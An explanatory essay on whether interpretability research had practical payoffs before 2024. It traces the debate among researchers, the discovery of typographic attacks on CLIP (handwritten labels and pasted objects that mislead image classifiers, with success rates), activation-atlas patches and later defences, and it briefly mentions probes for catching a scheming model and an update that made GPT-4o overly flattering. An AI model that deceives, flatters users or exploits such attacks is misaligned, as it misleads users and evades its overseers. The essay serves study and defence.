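# Practical payoffs claimed for interpretability research before 2024

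## The demand for practical results and how to test a claimed one

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Its scientific aim is to find out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and its practical aim is to give engineers better ways to check, repair and control them. In 2022 and 2023 several researchers, some of them active in the field, argued that it had done little to achieve the practical aim. Others answered with examples, which ranged from a weakness in an image model that anyone could exploit with a pen to a component of language models that seemed to have inspired new architectures. For each example, it is reasonable to ask whether a simpler method might have produced the same result.

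### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation in layers, using millions or billions of constants called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task, so no programmer writes the intermediate steps. Chris Olah, who has led interpretability research at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared this with ordinary software in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary file that a machine runs. Training produces the equivalent of the binary directly from an objective. Olah described mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to recover something like the missing source code.

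For each input, every part of a network produces a number or a list of numbers, called its activations. A neuron is a single unit in a layer and has one activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector. Some neurons track a property that a person can name. In Olah's examples from image classifiers, one neuron responds to car windows, another to wheels, and a third to whole cars. The weights between these neurons make sense once someone has worked out what each neuron responds to. Windows excite the car neuron when they appear at the top, and wheels excite it when they appear at the bottom. A circuit is a connected set of components, like this one, that together carry out an identifiable computation. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah's leading explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so a feature often corresponds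 to a weighted combination of neurons rather than a single neuron.

GPT-type language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Their attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Neel Nanda, who worked on interpretability at Anthropic and then at Google DeepMind, explained the mechanism in a September 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. Each position has a query, which encodes the kind of information to look for, a key, which encodes the kind of information available there, and a value, which is the information itself. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier ones and copies over the values where the match is best. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts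 the token that followed it.

To test what a component does, researchers often ablate it, meaning they remove it or replace its output, for instance with its average over many inputs, and see what the model loses. A linear probe, which requires less theory, is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for labelled inputs, such as true and false statements. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry the information, but the model may not use it. In behavioural testing, the researcher varies the inputs and records the outputs without examining the network's internals.

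How much of this counts as "mechanistic" depends partly on how the term is defined, and that affects the dispute. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate on the forum LessWrong, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) agreed on a narrow definition, in which mechanistic work starts from low-level parts such as neurons and circuits, matches them to the steps of an algorithm that a person can follow, and builds upward from there. A probe uses the model's internals without this reverse-engineering. When a commenter gave a lie detector for AI models as an example of the useful results the field should aim for, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that it fell outside the definition.

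Christopher Potts, who works on language and AI at Stanford, defines interpretability much more broadly than Greenblatt does. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) includes even loose, partly intuitive analysis of how attention behaves. A list of successes can therefore be long under Potts's definition and almost empty under Greenblatt's, even if both are right about the facts.

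### The charge

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, criticised the field from an engineering standpoint in a series of posts in February 2023. He wrote that mechanistic work from the AI safety community had produced few useful regularisers (additions to the training objective that discourage unwanted solutions), few techniques for diagnosing, debugging or editing models, and few architectures. He blamed this partly on how researchers chose their problems. He said they presented their clearest examples and studied small networks on tasks for which a person could write the program by hand, whereas engineers use neural networks when nobody can. Skilled people also had to work out the explanations themselves, which would take more effort as models grew.

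Casper objected that exploration on toy problems took up most of the field's effort, but he did not want exploratory research to stop, and he found several of the published explanations convincing. He also thought that most interpretability research of every kind had little to offer a working engineer, though he kept a reading list of about twenty works that he considered useful to one.

Casper's most broadly applicable argument is that a difficult method deserves no extra credit for its difficulty if an easy one does the same job. One of his examples was feature visualisation, in which a researcher synthesises images that strongly excite a chosen neuron. In the original work, researchers had checked their interpretations of these synthetic images against ordinary pictures from the dataset that excited the same neuron, and Casper wondered why they shouldn't just use the ordinary pictures.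 In 2020, Judy Borowski and colleagues had asked people to predict a neuron's responses using each kind of image, and people did better with the ordinary pictures. A reader replied that synthetic images can isolate which aspect of a picture a neuron responds to when the ordinary pictures leave several candidates. Casper accepted that as a reason for using both, but still wanted the evaluation to be based on tasks.

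He said three kinds of result would persuade him: correctly predicting something new about how a model will handle certain inputs, controlling a model through edits guided by the explanation, or replacing a network with a simpler program that does the same non-trivial job.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, went further in August 2023. Nanda had earlier published a list of about twenty ways interpretability might reduce the risks from advanced AI. Segerie rejected most of them and argued that whatever one wants to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it. To guard against a deceptive model, for example, he preferred to have models reason step by step in plain English, where people can monitor the text. His criticism is much broader than Casper's and therefore weaker. Greenblatt, who had been planning a similar critique until he read Segerie's,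 thought it overgeneralised from the poor prospects of full reverse-engineering to more modest uses of a model's internals. Segerie later became more hopeful, mainly because of new methods for decomposing activations and using them to steer models.

One commenter made the more basic objection that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone knew how it worked, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its applications. This is a good argument for funding the research, but the commenter in effect concedes Casper's complaint, which was about what the field had produced so far.

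### What the examples were meant to show

Not everyone who cited examples in reply presented them as engineering successes. In February 2023, Nanda, the field's most visible advocate that year, appeared on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, and described much of the current work as basic science. He thought people could spoil such work by being too goal-directed, and he expected results to turn out useful in ways he could not foresee. He did mention one possible application, a recent architecture he named as S4, which sounded to him as if induction heads might have inspired it. But he was unsure whether the architecture would matter, and he raised it as a worry, because research he hoped would make AI safer might instead be helping companies build stronger models. The same example can therefore be a payoff for engineers and a setback for safety.

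By September, Nanda was arguing that induction heads had vindicated the strategy of studying small models first. Researchers had found them in a two-layer model and then, he told The Inside View, in essentially every model anyone had examined, up to 70 billion parameters. (The published study stopped at 13 billion; Nanda had checked a larger DeepMind model on his own.) He was most confident about the algorithm he had found in a small transformer for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Olah also cited induction heads as a scientific result, because their formation coincides with a visible bump in a model's training curve, which connects a small component to the behaviour of the whole model. He knew that much of his audience might need persuading, and recalled that a longtime colleague had once told him all interpretability research was bullshit.

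The clearest concession came in December, when Greenblatt opened the LessWrong debate by saying that mechanistic interpretability was not currently useful, and Nanda basically agreed with respect to uses outside interpretability itself. He hesitated only over the stronger claim that it was *very far* from being useful. He thought the work was worth continuing because the inside of a language model might have been an incomprehensible mess but had turned out to have structure. He again cited induction heads, along with a neuron that fires on French text. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, disputed whether induction heads in the strict sense exist. Greenblatt agreed that models have more structure than chance would produce, but thought that was far too low a bar.

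Nanda and Greenblatt disagreed partly about how complete an explanation has to be. Researchers can measure completeness by replacing a component with what the explanation says it should do and seeing how much of the model's performance survives. Nanda's best case was an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, that reduces the chance of the model repeating certain earlier words. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40%. Greenblatt thought that large models would need something nearer 99%. By his rough calculation, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5, so the unexplained part could include everything that makes GPT-4 worth worrying about. Nanda replied that some of the shortfall may come from ablation, a crude method that disturbs the model in ways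 unrelated to the explanation, and that an explanation can be useful even if it captures only the gist. These percentages don't measure practical payoff, because an explanation's score doesn't determine whether it leads to a tool.

Potts is the one who offers examples squarely as engineering wins. He wrote in August 2025, for a meeting of academic and industry researchers, and in answer to the complaint that interpretability does not lead to improvements he listed four:

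- In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus devised a way of tracing a network's responses back to the input image, and used it to find a classifier that set the state of the art on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition benchmark of the time.
- The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, a family of sequence models that carry a running summary of the text forward. Potts names H3 and BASED.
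- Causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network's internals implement a given algorithm, improved the steering of language models from within.
- Register tokens, extra blank inputs that a model can use as working space, improved vision transformers.

Potts says that he could make the list very long. He adds better methods of encoding each word's position in a transformer's input, which he also traces to careful study of how models represent position. He gives each item a clause or a sentence, as one would expect in a short discussion paper, and compares none of them with a simpler route to the same improvement. He is much less confident about safety, where he had no success to point to. His test case is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the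 later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no finding about circuits or activations was involved.

Other examples are known as practical payoffs because the original researchers presented them that way. OpenAI, which trained CLIP to match images with captions, itself linked inspecting the model to attacking it. One neuron in CLIP responds both to piggy banks and to written dollar signs, and by triggering it with the writing, the team got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank. The researchers who developed methods for editing individual facts in language models likewise presented them as products of their own studies of where models store facts, and fact editing does not appear in Potts's list. The disputants were not neutral either, since Nanda had co-written the papers on induction heads and modular addition, and Potts had helped to develop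 causal abstraction. Most of these examples were therefore first credited to interpretability by people who had a stake in them, though this does not make the claims false.

### Four questions for each example

The same four questions can separate a payoff from an interesting finding with a practical story attached.

1. Did inspection of the model's internals come first?
2. What tool or fix followed?
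3. Could behavioural testing, probes, fine-tuning or better data have produced it?
4. Did it beat those alternatives, or come into use?

Papers, dates and contribution notes can often answer the first question. The second rules out results that only improve understanding. A tool, a repair or a design change counts, as does a newly exposed weakness that someone can act on. An explanation of how a small model adds numbers does not count unless it led to something usable.

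The third question is the counterfactual test. Near the end of the December debate, Greenblatt asked whether researchers could have learned the same facts by just playing with the model or from simple probing experiments. He was willing to support mechanistic work that could not yet compete with other methods, but it disappointed him when researchers did not seriously try those methods and compare. The same test had come up earlier in the debate, when Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suggested that researchers might catch a scheming model by watching for neurons associated with deception to fire during an innocent-looking request. Greenblatt replied that a probe trained to recognise deception would do this better, without anyone having to identify neurons first. Shlegeris thought it simpler still to ask the model questions. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first,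 though he would have trusted an interpretable component somewhat more if someone could find one.

Probes are harder to classify than the other alternatives because they too read a model's activations. If a probe matches a tool that took months of circuit analysis to build, the result is evidence against the practical value of the mechanistic programme, but it still counts as a success for interpretability in Potts's broad sense. Probes have since become a harder baseline to beat. By the time Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models and regarded the field as one useful tool among many. According to Wiblin's summary, simple probes had outperformed more elaborate techniques in recent experiments. Two other alternatives, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on selected examples) and better data, change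 a model's behaviour directly without explaining its internals.

The last question resembles the third but can have a different answer. A method for editing facts might only have been discoverable by studying a model's internals, yet still do worse than fine-tuning at the job an engineer needs done. An architecture might be widely used even though its designers would have arrived at it without such a study. Adoption is also weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because engineers often use whatever is available.

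Knowing whether a result came before or after someone inspected a model's internals does not establish whether the result depended on the inspection. Suppose a team finds a neuron in an image model that responds both to a thing and to its written name, and builds an attack from it. A tester who photographed a few objects with labels stuck to them might have found the same attack in an afternoon. Conversely, engineers may notice odd behaviour from outside but make no progress until someone examines the activations and finds the cause. In that case, inspection made the fix possible even though it came second. According to the contribution notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh and colleagues, 2021), the paper on CLIP's neurons, Alec Radford first observed that CLIP was learning to read. He proposed typographic attacks, which use written words to make the model misclassify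 a picture, once it was clear that the model used text to classify images. The notes are valuable evidence about the sequence of events, but they do not indicate how long the attack would have taken to surface if nobody had looked at a neuron.

Hindsight also distorts the answer, usually in favour of the simple method. Once a weakness is public, anyone can describe a simple test for it, which can make it seem that the test would have led to the discovery. But it is much easier to devise a test that confirms a known weakness than a search that would have found an unknown one. Better evidence comes from people who reached the same result without examining the model's internals, or from a direct comparison in which the simple method was designed without using the finding.

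Segerie mentioned the logit lens, which interpretability researchers developed to watch a language model's prediction form by reading provisional predictions from its middle layers. A paper on making models run faster used a very similar method without citing it. The idea may have come from interpretability, or it may have been worked out independently, and knowing which method came first would not show which of these happened.

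## How typographic attacks on CLIP were found

OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, in January 2021. In March, OpenAI researchers showed that a handwritten label could make it mistake an apple for an iPod. They attributed the mistake to neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name. It is less clear how much studying those neurons helped them find the attack, because CLIP's developers had already noticed from its outputs that it could recognise written words.

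### How CLIP classifies a picture

Most image classifiers of the time learned a fixed list of categories from pictures that people had labelled by hand. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead collected 400 million pictures from the internet with the ordinary text that accompanied them, and trained two networks together on these pairs. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length.

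CLIP was trained in batches of 32,768 picture-text pairs. A batch of N pairs has N² possible combinations of a picture and a text, and only N of them are real. The training objective rewards a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) for the N real pairs and a low one for the other N² − N. To do well, the model has to match each picture to its text, and each text to its picture, from the whole batch.

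A user can then classify pictures without any further training. The user writes out the candidate categories, usually in a phrase such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each phrase into a vector. If v is the vector for the picture and t_k the vector for category k, the probability that CLIP assigns to category k is

p(k) = exp(s · cos(v, t_k)) / Σ_j exp(s · cos(v, t_j))

where s is a scaling factor that the model learns during training, up to a limit of 100. At that limit, a lead of only 0.02 in cosine similarity makes one category about seven times as probable as another, so a small shift in the picture's vector can change the answer. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the categories. The best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet in this way, which matched the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained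 on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

Written words can enter CLIP by two routes. Category names go through the text encoder, as intended. Writing in a photograph, such as a shop sign or the text on a meme, goes through the image encoder as pixels, and typographic attacks use this route. Nobody designed the image encoder to recognise words, but training probably encouraged it to, because a picture containing the word "pizza" is more likely than most to have a caption about pizza.

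### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

Gabriel Goh led the study of CLIP's internals published as *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. His team examined several versions of the model but focused on the image encoder of a mid-sized one, RN50x4, and mainly on the thousands of neurons in its last convolutional layer. For each neuron, they looked at synthetic images made by feature visualisation and at dataset examples, the pictures from a large collection that activated the neuron most. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which words produced the strongest response.

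Ordinary feature visualisation works badly on a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture, because the synthetic image tends to mix them or show only one. Goh therefore developed a version that steers the synthesis towards a chosen theme. The team collected pictures on the theme, such as faces or text, and trained a linear probe on the model's lower layers to tell them from other pictures. They then added the probe's weights to the objective maximised during synthesis. This could produce a face in one image and a word in another for the same neuron.

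The first striking find was neuron 244. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". The team called such neurons multimodal, after neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of a particular person. For contrast, they showed a neuron from InceptionV1, the classifier that won the 2014 ImageNet competition. That neuron responds to people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

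The pictures that activate a neuron most strongly can give a misleading idea of what it responds to, so the team labelled pictures across the whole range of activation for a few neurons. They labelled about 650 for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90% of the pictures that activated it beyond 30 standard deviations were related to him, while some that activated it less showed associates such as Mike Pence. In a sample of 50 neurons from the layer, the team judged 76% interpretable and another 18% to respond to several unrelated things that each made sense alone.

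These methods miss some of what the model can do. CLIP often recognises photographs of San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's team reported that they could not find a San Francisco neuron. They believed the information was somewhere in the activations in a less tidy form. Searching for weaknesses one neuron at a time would probably miss those that depend on such information.

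### From the finance neuron to the labelled apple

Neuron 1330, which OpenAI named the finance neuron, led CLIP to mistake the dog for a piggy bank. It responds to piggy banks, dollar signs, and images of words such as "price" and "cheap".

Turning this observation into an attack also requires knowing that the neuron affects the classification. The team studied this with a sparse linear probe, a classifier that assigns each ImageNet category using as few neurons as possible. With an average of three neurons per category, the right answer was among the probe's top five 56.4% of the time, so a single neuron could provide much of the evidence for a category. If dollar signs activate a neuron that counts towards "piggy bank", adding them to any picture should make that answer more likely, as it did for the dog.

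The team then put handwritten wrong labels on several common objects and photographed them, and the labels often changed the classification. HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021) quotes OpenAI's description of the best-known case, in which a Granny Smith apple with a paper label was classified as an "iPod". Earlier researchers had made adversarial patches, stickers that cause a network to misclassify whatever they are attached to. A written label has a similar effect, but the attacker needs neither a computer nor access to the model, and the team remarked that a six-year-old could carry out the attack.

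Examining neurons seems to have contributed less to the "iPod" attack than to the dollar-sign attack. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* lists nine attack texts that the team tested systematically and explains how they found each one. They found three by looking through the model's neurons for sensitivity to particular text: dollar signs for piggy bank, "trash" for waste container and "meow" for Siamese cat. They found the other six ("rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library") by searching the ImageNet category names for short ones that worked as attacks by themselves, which requires only the model's outputs. Both examples in The Decoder's report on the attack, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, used words from this second search: an apple labelled "iPod" and a dog classified as a pizza because of the word "pizza".

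### How often the attacks worked

The researchers automated the test because a few photographs cannot establish how reliable an attack is, and duct tape and markers, as they put it, "don't scale". They placed eight copies of the attack text on each of 1,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, always in the same font and at the same arbitrarily chosen positions. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's first choice to the target category. The classifier was right on 74.2% of the pictures before any text was added.

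In one example, the classifier's top label for a picture of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua" at 17.5%. With "pizza" written over the dog, the top label became "pizza" at 83.7%, and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%. The success rate, measured with linear probes, varied by text, as the results for four of the nine texts show.

| Target category | Text added | How the team found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
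|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | Inspecting neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | Searching category names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | Inspecting neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | Inspecting neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The team reported that its best attack succeeded 97% of the time while changing around 7% of the pixels. It considered this competitive with adversarial patches, though those were tested on a different model. Dollar signs, the text with the clearest neuron-level explanation, worked on just over a third of the pictures.

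The results are good evidence that the weakness is real. Text laid over a picture might lower the right answer's score by covering part of the object, but that would seldom make one particular category out of a thousand come first. However, the rates do not show how often an arbitrary word would work, because the team chose texts that already looked effective. They also kept the font and layout fixed.

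It is harder to tell from these results whether the finance neuron (neuron 1330) caused the dog to be classified as a piggy bank. The experiments measured the final classification, and many neurons may respond to dollar signs. The classifier in the test was also much more accurate than the three-neuron probe, so it must have used more evidence. Silencing neuron 1330 and repeating the attack would be a direct test. In a comparable test elsewhere in the study, the team artificially raised an emotion neuron's activation on a blank image and confirmed that the score for the matching emotion word went up. The neuron explanation for typographic attacks is plausible and fits the results, but the success rates would look the same if other neurons produced the effect.

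### Who noticed first

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* traces the idea for the attack to CLIP's neurons. The team had seen how strongly they react to text and wondered whether handwriting alone could fool the model. The paper's contribution notes complicate this account by crediting the proposal to Alec Radford, who developed CLIP and had been the first to see it learning to read. They credit Goh with discovering multimodal neurons, and Goh and Michael Petrov with finding the Spider-Man neuron among the dataset examples. Chelsea Voss then confirmed in tests that the attacks worked. She studied how neurons responded to words from a dictionary only after finishing those tests, so at least some of the systematic work on neurons and text came after the attacks.

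The discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images prompted Radford's proposal, but the notes do not record who made the discovery or how. It may have come from studying the neurons, since Radford advised Goh every week and a neuron that responds to dollar signs and counts towards "piggy bank" is an instance of CLIP using text to classify. It may equally have come from the model's behaviour, which Radford had been following for longer.

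The CLIP paper supports the second possibility. Radford and colleagues wrote that they noticed a primitive ability to recognise text early in the model's development, and that it seemed to improve steadily. They then measured it on five datasets, using only the model's outputs and simple classifiers trained on its features. Zero-shot CLIP recognised 90.0% of individual words cropped from photographs, but 51.0% of house numbers from street scenes. On handwritten digits it scored 88.4%, below the 92.5% of a basic classifier working directly on the pixels.

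To test more than character recognition, the researchers rendered sentences from film reviews as images of black text on a white background and trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features to tell whether each review was positive or negative. It got 80.5% right, about as many as a simple language baseline that received the actual text. The best of 56 other image models got 59.0%, and guessing would get about 50%. The researchers could therefore conclude, without examining any neurons, that CLIP's image encoder was extracting some of the meaning of the words.

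In all five datasets, however, the text was part of what the model was supposed to judge. None put a misleading word next to an object to test whether CLIP would label the image by the word or the object. Still, someone who knew only the results in the CLIP paper could reasonably have inferred that the model's ability to read text might also be a weakness.

The most likely account is that Radford learned from CLIP's behaviour that it could recognise text, and the idea of turning this into an attack took shape during a project on neurons that he advised. That project was not independent of the work on CLIP itself, since Goh also co-wrote the CLIP paper. The study of neurons offered an explanation of why the attack works, but the published record does not show that the study was needed to find the attack.

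The neurons contributed more clearly to the choice of words. The team found "meow" by looking at what excited a neuron. A search through category names would have missed it, because no ImageNet category has that name. An obvious alternative is to write each of several thousand common words on a few pictures and record which categories CLIP outputs. A person asked for words associated with rubbish bins would also think of "trash" fairly quickly.

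### What the outputs alone revealed

David Noever and Samantha Miller Noever of PeopleTec, an American technology company, tried many more variations in the same month. In *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021), they fed CLIP altered pictures and compared its answers with those of ResNeXt, a classifier trained only on images. They discussed their results in terms of multimodal neurons but did not measure any.

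They confirmed the basic effect. With the word "bee" written on it, an apple became a bee, in one case with more than 98% confidence. The word "beetle", which was not among the available categories, also produced "bee". They then explored conditions that OpenAI's fixed layout had left out:

- A small "bike" on a picture of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while larger labels reading "mountain bike" and "oxcart" did change it.
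- Against a background crowded with other words, the attacking word had to be much larger than the rest.
- In one set of pictures black letters changed the answer and red ones failed.
- Misspelling "Granny" as "Grannie" was enough to make one attack fail, although other misspelled labels worked.
- With street signs, CLIP followed the object rather than the writing.

These details are useful to anyone defending or attacking a system, and no one needed to look inside the model to get them. The evidence is thin, though. Noever and Noever reported individual pictures they had made themselves and gave no success rates, so an attack with red letters may have failed because of that one picture rather than a general rule.

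Their work doesn't show whether outsiders would have found the attack on their own, because it started from Goh's results and cited them. It does show that finding the attack took little equipment, since CLIP was publicly available and each test consisted of editing a picture and reading the model's answer. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues were still developing defences against the attack four years after its discovery, in *Dyslexify* (2025).

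### An earlier case: the activation atlas

Two years before the CLIP study, researchers used a picture of a network's internals to devise ways of fooling it. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of what InceptionV1 had learned, since existing methods showed either one neuron or the response to one image.

To make an activation atlas, the researchers ran a million ImageNet pictures through the network and kept one activation vector for each, taken from a randomly chosen position in the layer of interest. An algorithm then arranged the vectors on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. The researchers divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and used feature visualisation to turn each average into a small image. The result looks like a map, with regions for things such as fur, water,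 fruit and text.

The researchers also estimated which categories each cell supports by multiplying an activation vector by the gradient of a category's score, which measures how fast the score rises as each neuron becomes more active. They could then arrange the cells by which of two similar categories each favoured.

When the researchers compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one image on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, and the category it supported most strongly was "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using the same features for locomotives and divers' air tanks, so the researchers added something resembling a locomotive to a picture of a snorkeller to see whether it would push the answer towards "scuba diver". In a comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", a cell on the shark side also supported "baseball", apparently because the red stitching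 on a ball resembles white teeth in a pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the network answered "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it answered "baseball". A third comparison suggested that adding noodles would make the network classify a frying pan as a wok, though this patch worked less well on the example picture.

In a broader test, the researchers made ten patches for each comparison and pasted each one onto 1,000 pictures. The patches produced the intended category in about 40% of pictures, or about 50% when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise to make sure that the effect did not come merely from covering part of the picture.

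The order of events is much clearer here than with CLIP. The researchers first saw the atlas, then guessed from it that a baseball would make a whale look like a shark, and then tried it. They wrote that the atlas had revealed the patches "before we knew to look for them". But the practical result was weaker. They acknowledged that adversarial patches worked far more reliably, that many comparisons yielded no usable patch, and that they had tested only one network. Their patches also depended on a particular pair of categories, whereas a written label can work on almost any object.

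An engineer without an atlas would probably have started with error analysis, listing the categories the network confuses most often and looking at the pictures it gets wrong. This might well have revealed the role of noodles. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training data contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. If so, the network should mislabel some ordinary test pictures of noodles in a frying pan as woks, and someone looking through the errors would notice what they had in common.

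Error analysis is much less likely to have led to the baseball, because it only covers pictures in the test set, and whales seldom appear next to baseballs. Mistakes between whales and sharks might have drawn attention to open mouths and teeth, but not to sports equipment. The locomotive would have been similarly hard to find this way. Misclassified snorkellers could have shown that the network relies on air tanks, which is a sensible way to recognise a scuba diver, but not that other metal objects have the same effect.

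A more deliberate behavioural test could have found both. Someone could have pasted an object from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories onto ten pictures of grey whales, which would have taken 10,000 runs of the network. The baseball would have stood out because the network's answer was neither "grey whale" nor "baseball". Repeating the test for every category would have taken ten million runs, a large but feasible number for an image classifier. Carter and colleagues thought another approach would probably be better for finding such patches systematically. They compared their patches with random noise, not with the results of a search like this one, so their success rates do not show whether the patches they found with the atlas were unusually effective or just a few of the many that an exhaustive search would have found.

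## Defences against typographic attacks

By the end of 2022 researchers had two working defences against misleading labels, and neither required knowing which parts of CLIP process text. Defences that switch off specific parts of the model followed in 2025. These beat the earlier methods in several tests, but one team found that blurring any text in the picture before it reached CLIP worked better than switching off parts of the model.

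Most tests use the same three collections of photographs, in which everyday objects carry notes with the wrong name on them. The largest, RTA-100, has 1,000 pictures, and the other two have fewer than 200 each. A defence succeeds on a picture if CLIP names the object rather than the word. The defence also has to leave CLIP's accuracy on ordinary pictures roughly unchanged.

### Defences that treat the model as a black box

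The obvious remedy is to train CLIP on examples of the attack until it gives the right answers. The drawback is that fine-tuning on one narrow task often makes a model worse at others. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, got round this by going only part of the way. Their method, PAINT, fine-tunes CLIP on pictures with wrong labels added by computer and then averages the new weights with the old ones:

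θ_patched = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_fine-tuned

They choose α, a number between 0 and 1, by checking accuracy on held-out pictures for both the task they want to fix and one the model already does well. The same α applies to every weight in the network, so nobody has to know which weights matter. The patched model takes no more compute to run than the original.

Ilharco and colleagues reported that PAINT raised accuracy on real-world attacks by 41 percentage points, even though the training pictures were synthetic. Their headline finding that PAINT lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than one point comes from nine other tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost when defending against typographic attacks.

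Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, found a much smaller benefit from PAINT. On a small version of CLIP, it raised average accuracy across the three collections from 46.8% to 55.0% but lowered average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets from 61.6% to 59.6%. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Ilharco and colleagues mainly used a larger version and found that patching works better on larger models.

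Azuma and Matsui's own defence, Defense-Prefix, inserts one learned vector, in effect an invented word, before each category name and leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. A photograph of a dog wearing a tag that reads "mouse" normally produces a vector close to the one for "a photo of a mouse". Putting the invented word before "mouse" moves the phrase's vector, so the word on the tag no longer matches it as well.

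To learn the vector, Azuma and Matsui took pictures from 100 ImageNet categories and made a copy of each with a wrong category name written on it. Training then minimises the sum of two terms:

L = L_defence + 3 · L_identity

The defence term penalises wrong answers on the attacked copies. The identity term penalises any difference between CLIP's answers on the originals with and without the prefix, which keeps the category names close to their usual meanings. When Azuma and Matsui left out the identity term, accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped to 55.4%. With both terms it was 60.9%, less than a point below the undefended model, and accuracy on the three collections rose to 64.5%.

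PAINT did better on synthetic attacks (49.9%, against 44.2% for the prefix), perhaps because it involved fine-tuning the image encoder on similar pictures. But the prefix is easier to reuse. Azuma and Matsui added it, without further training, to an object detector built on CLIP. The detector's score on attacked pictures rose from 25.0 to 41.0 when they supplied the objects' locations and it only had to classify them. The gain was much smaller, from 11.0 to 14.4, when it also had to find the objects.

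PAINT and Defense-Prefix require only the knowledge that written words mislead CLIP and a program that can write words on pictures. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another defence based on further training and includes PAINT and Defense-Prefix among its baselines.

### Separating spelling from appearance

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau drew more directly on the 2021 study of CLIP's neurons in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022). They started from the multimodal neurons described in that study and asked whether CLIP's image vector nevertheless keeps written words separate from visual content. If it does, a suitable projection (a matrix that keeps some directions of a vector and discards others) should be able to remove the spelling and leave the rest. They trained such a projection, using ImageNet pictures and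 182,329 English words for the released version.

In Azuma and Matsui's comparison, the projection worked about as well as the prefix against real notes, with an accuracy of 63.6%. But on ordinary pictures it lowered accuracy by 12 points, to 49.5%. The drop was especially large for car models, from 58.7% to 40.3% on clean pictures, and on attacked ones the projection did worse than no defence. Few users would accept this unless they expected a large share of their pictures to carry misleading text. Azuma and Matsui tuned the prefix themselves but used the projection as released, so a projection tuned for the same test might have reduced accuracy less.

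The neuron study evidently inspired this work, but the defence operates on CLIP's output vectors and does not use any particular neuron. An engineer who knew only that CLIP could read text in images might have thought of training it.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, looked further inside. The versions of CLIP they studied are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and turn each patch into a token. An extra token, called the class token, collects information from the patches through the attention heads, layer by layer, and finally becomes the picture's vector. Because every layer adds its result to a running total, researchers can write the final vector as a sum and ask what each head contributed to it. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) gives an analogous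 sum for another type of CLIP encoder, in which attention appears only in the last layer:

image vector = Σ_h Σ_i a_i^h · z_i · W^h

Here z_i is the activation vector at position i of the picture, a_i^h is the weight attention head h gives that position, and W^h is the matrix that converts the activation into the head's output. Each term lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so researchers can compare it with the vector for any phrase. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt used this to find the phrases that best describe each head. For one head the list includes "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with five subjects" and "Image with a trio of friends", so the head seems to respond to the number of people in the picture.

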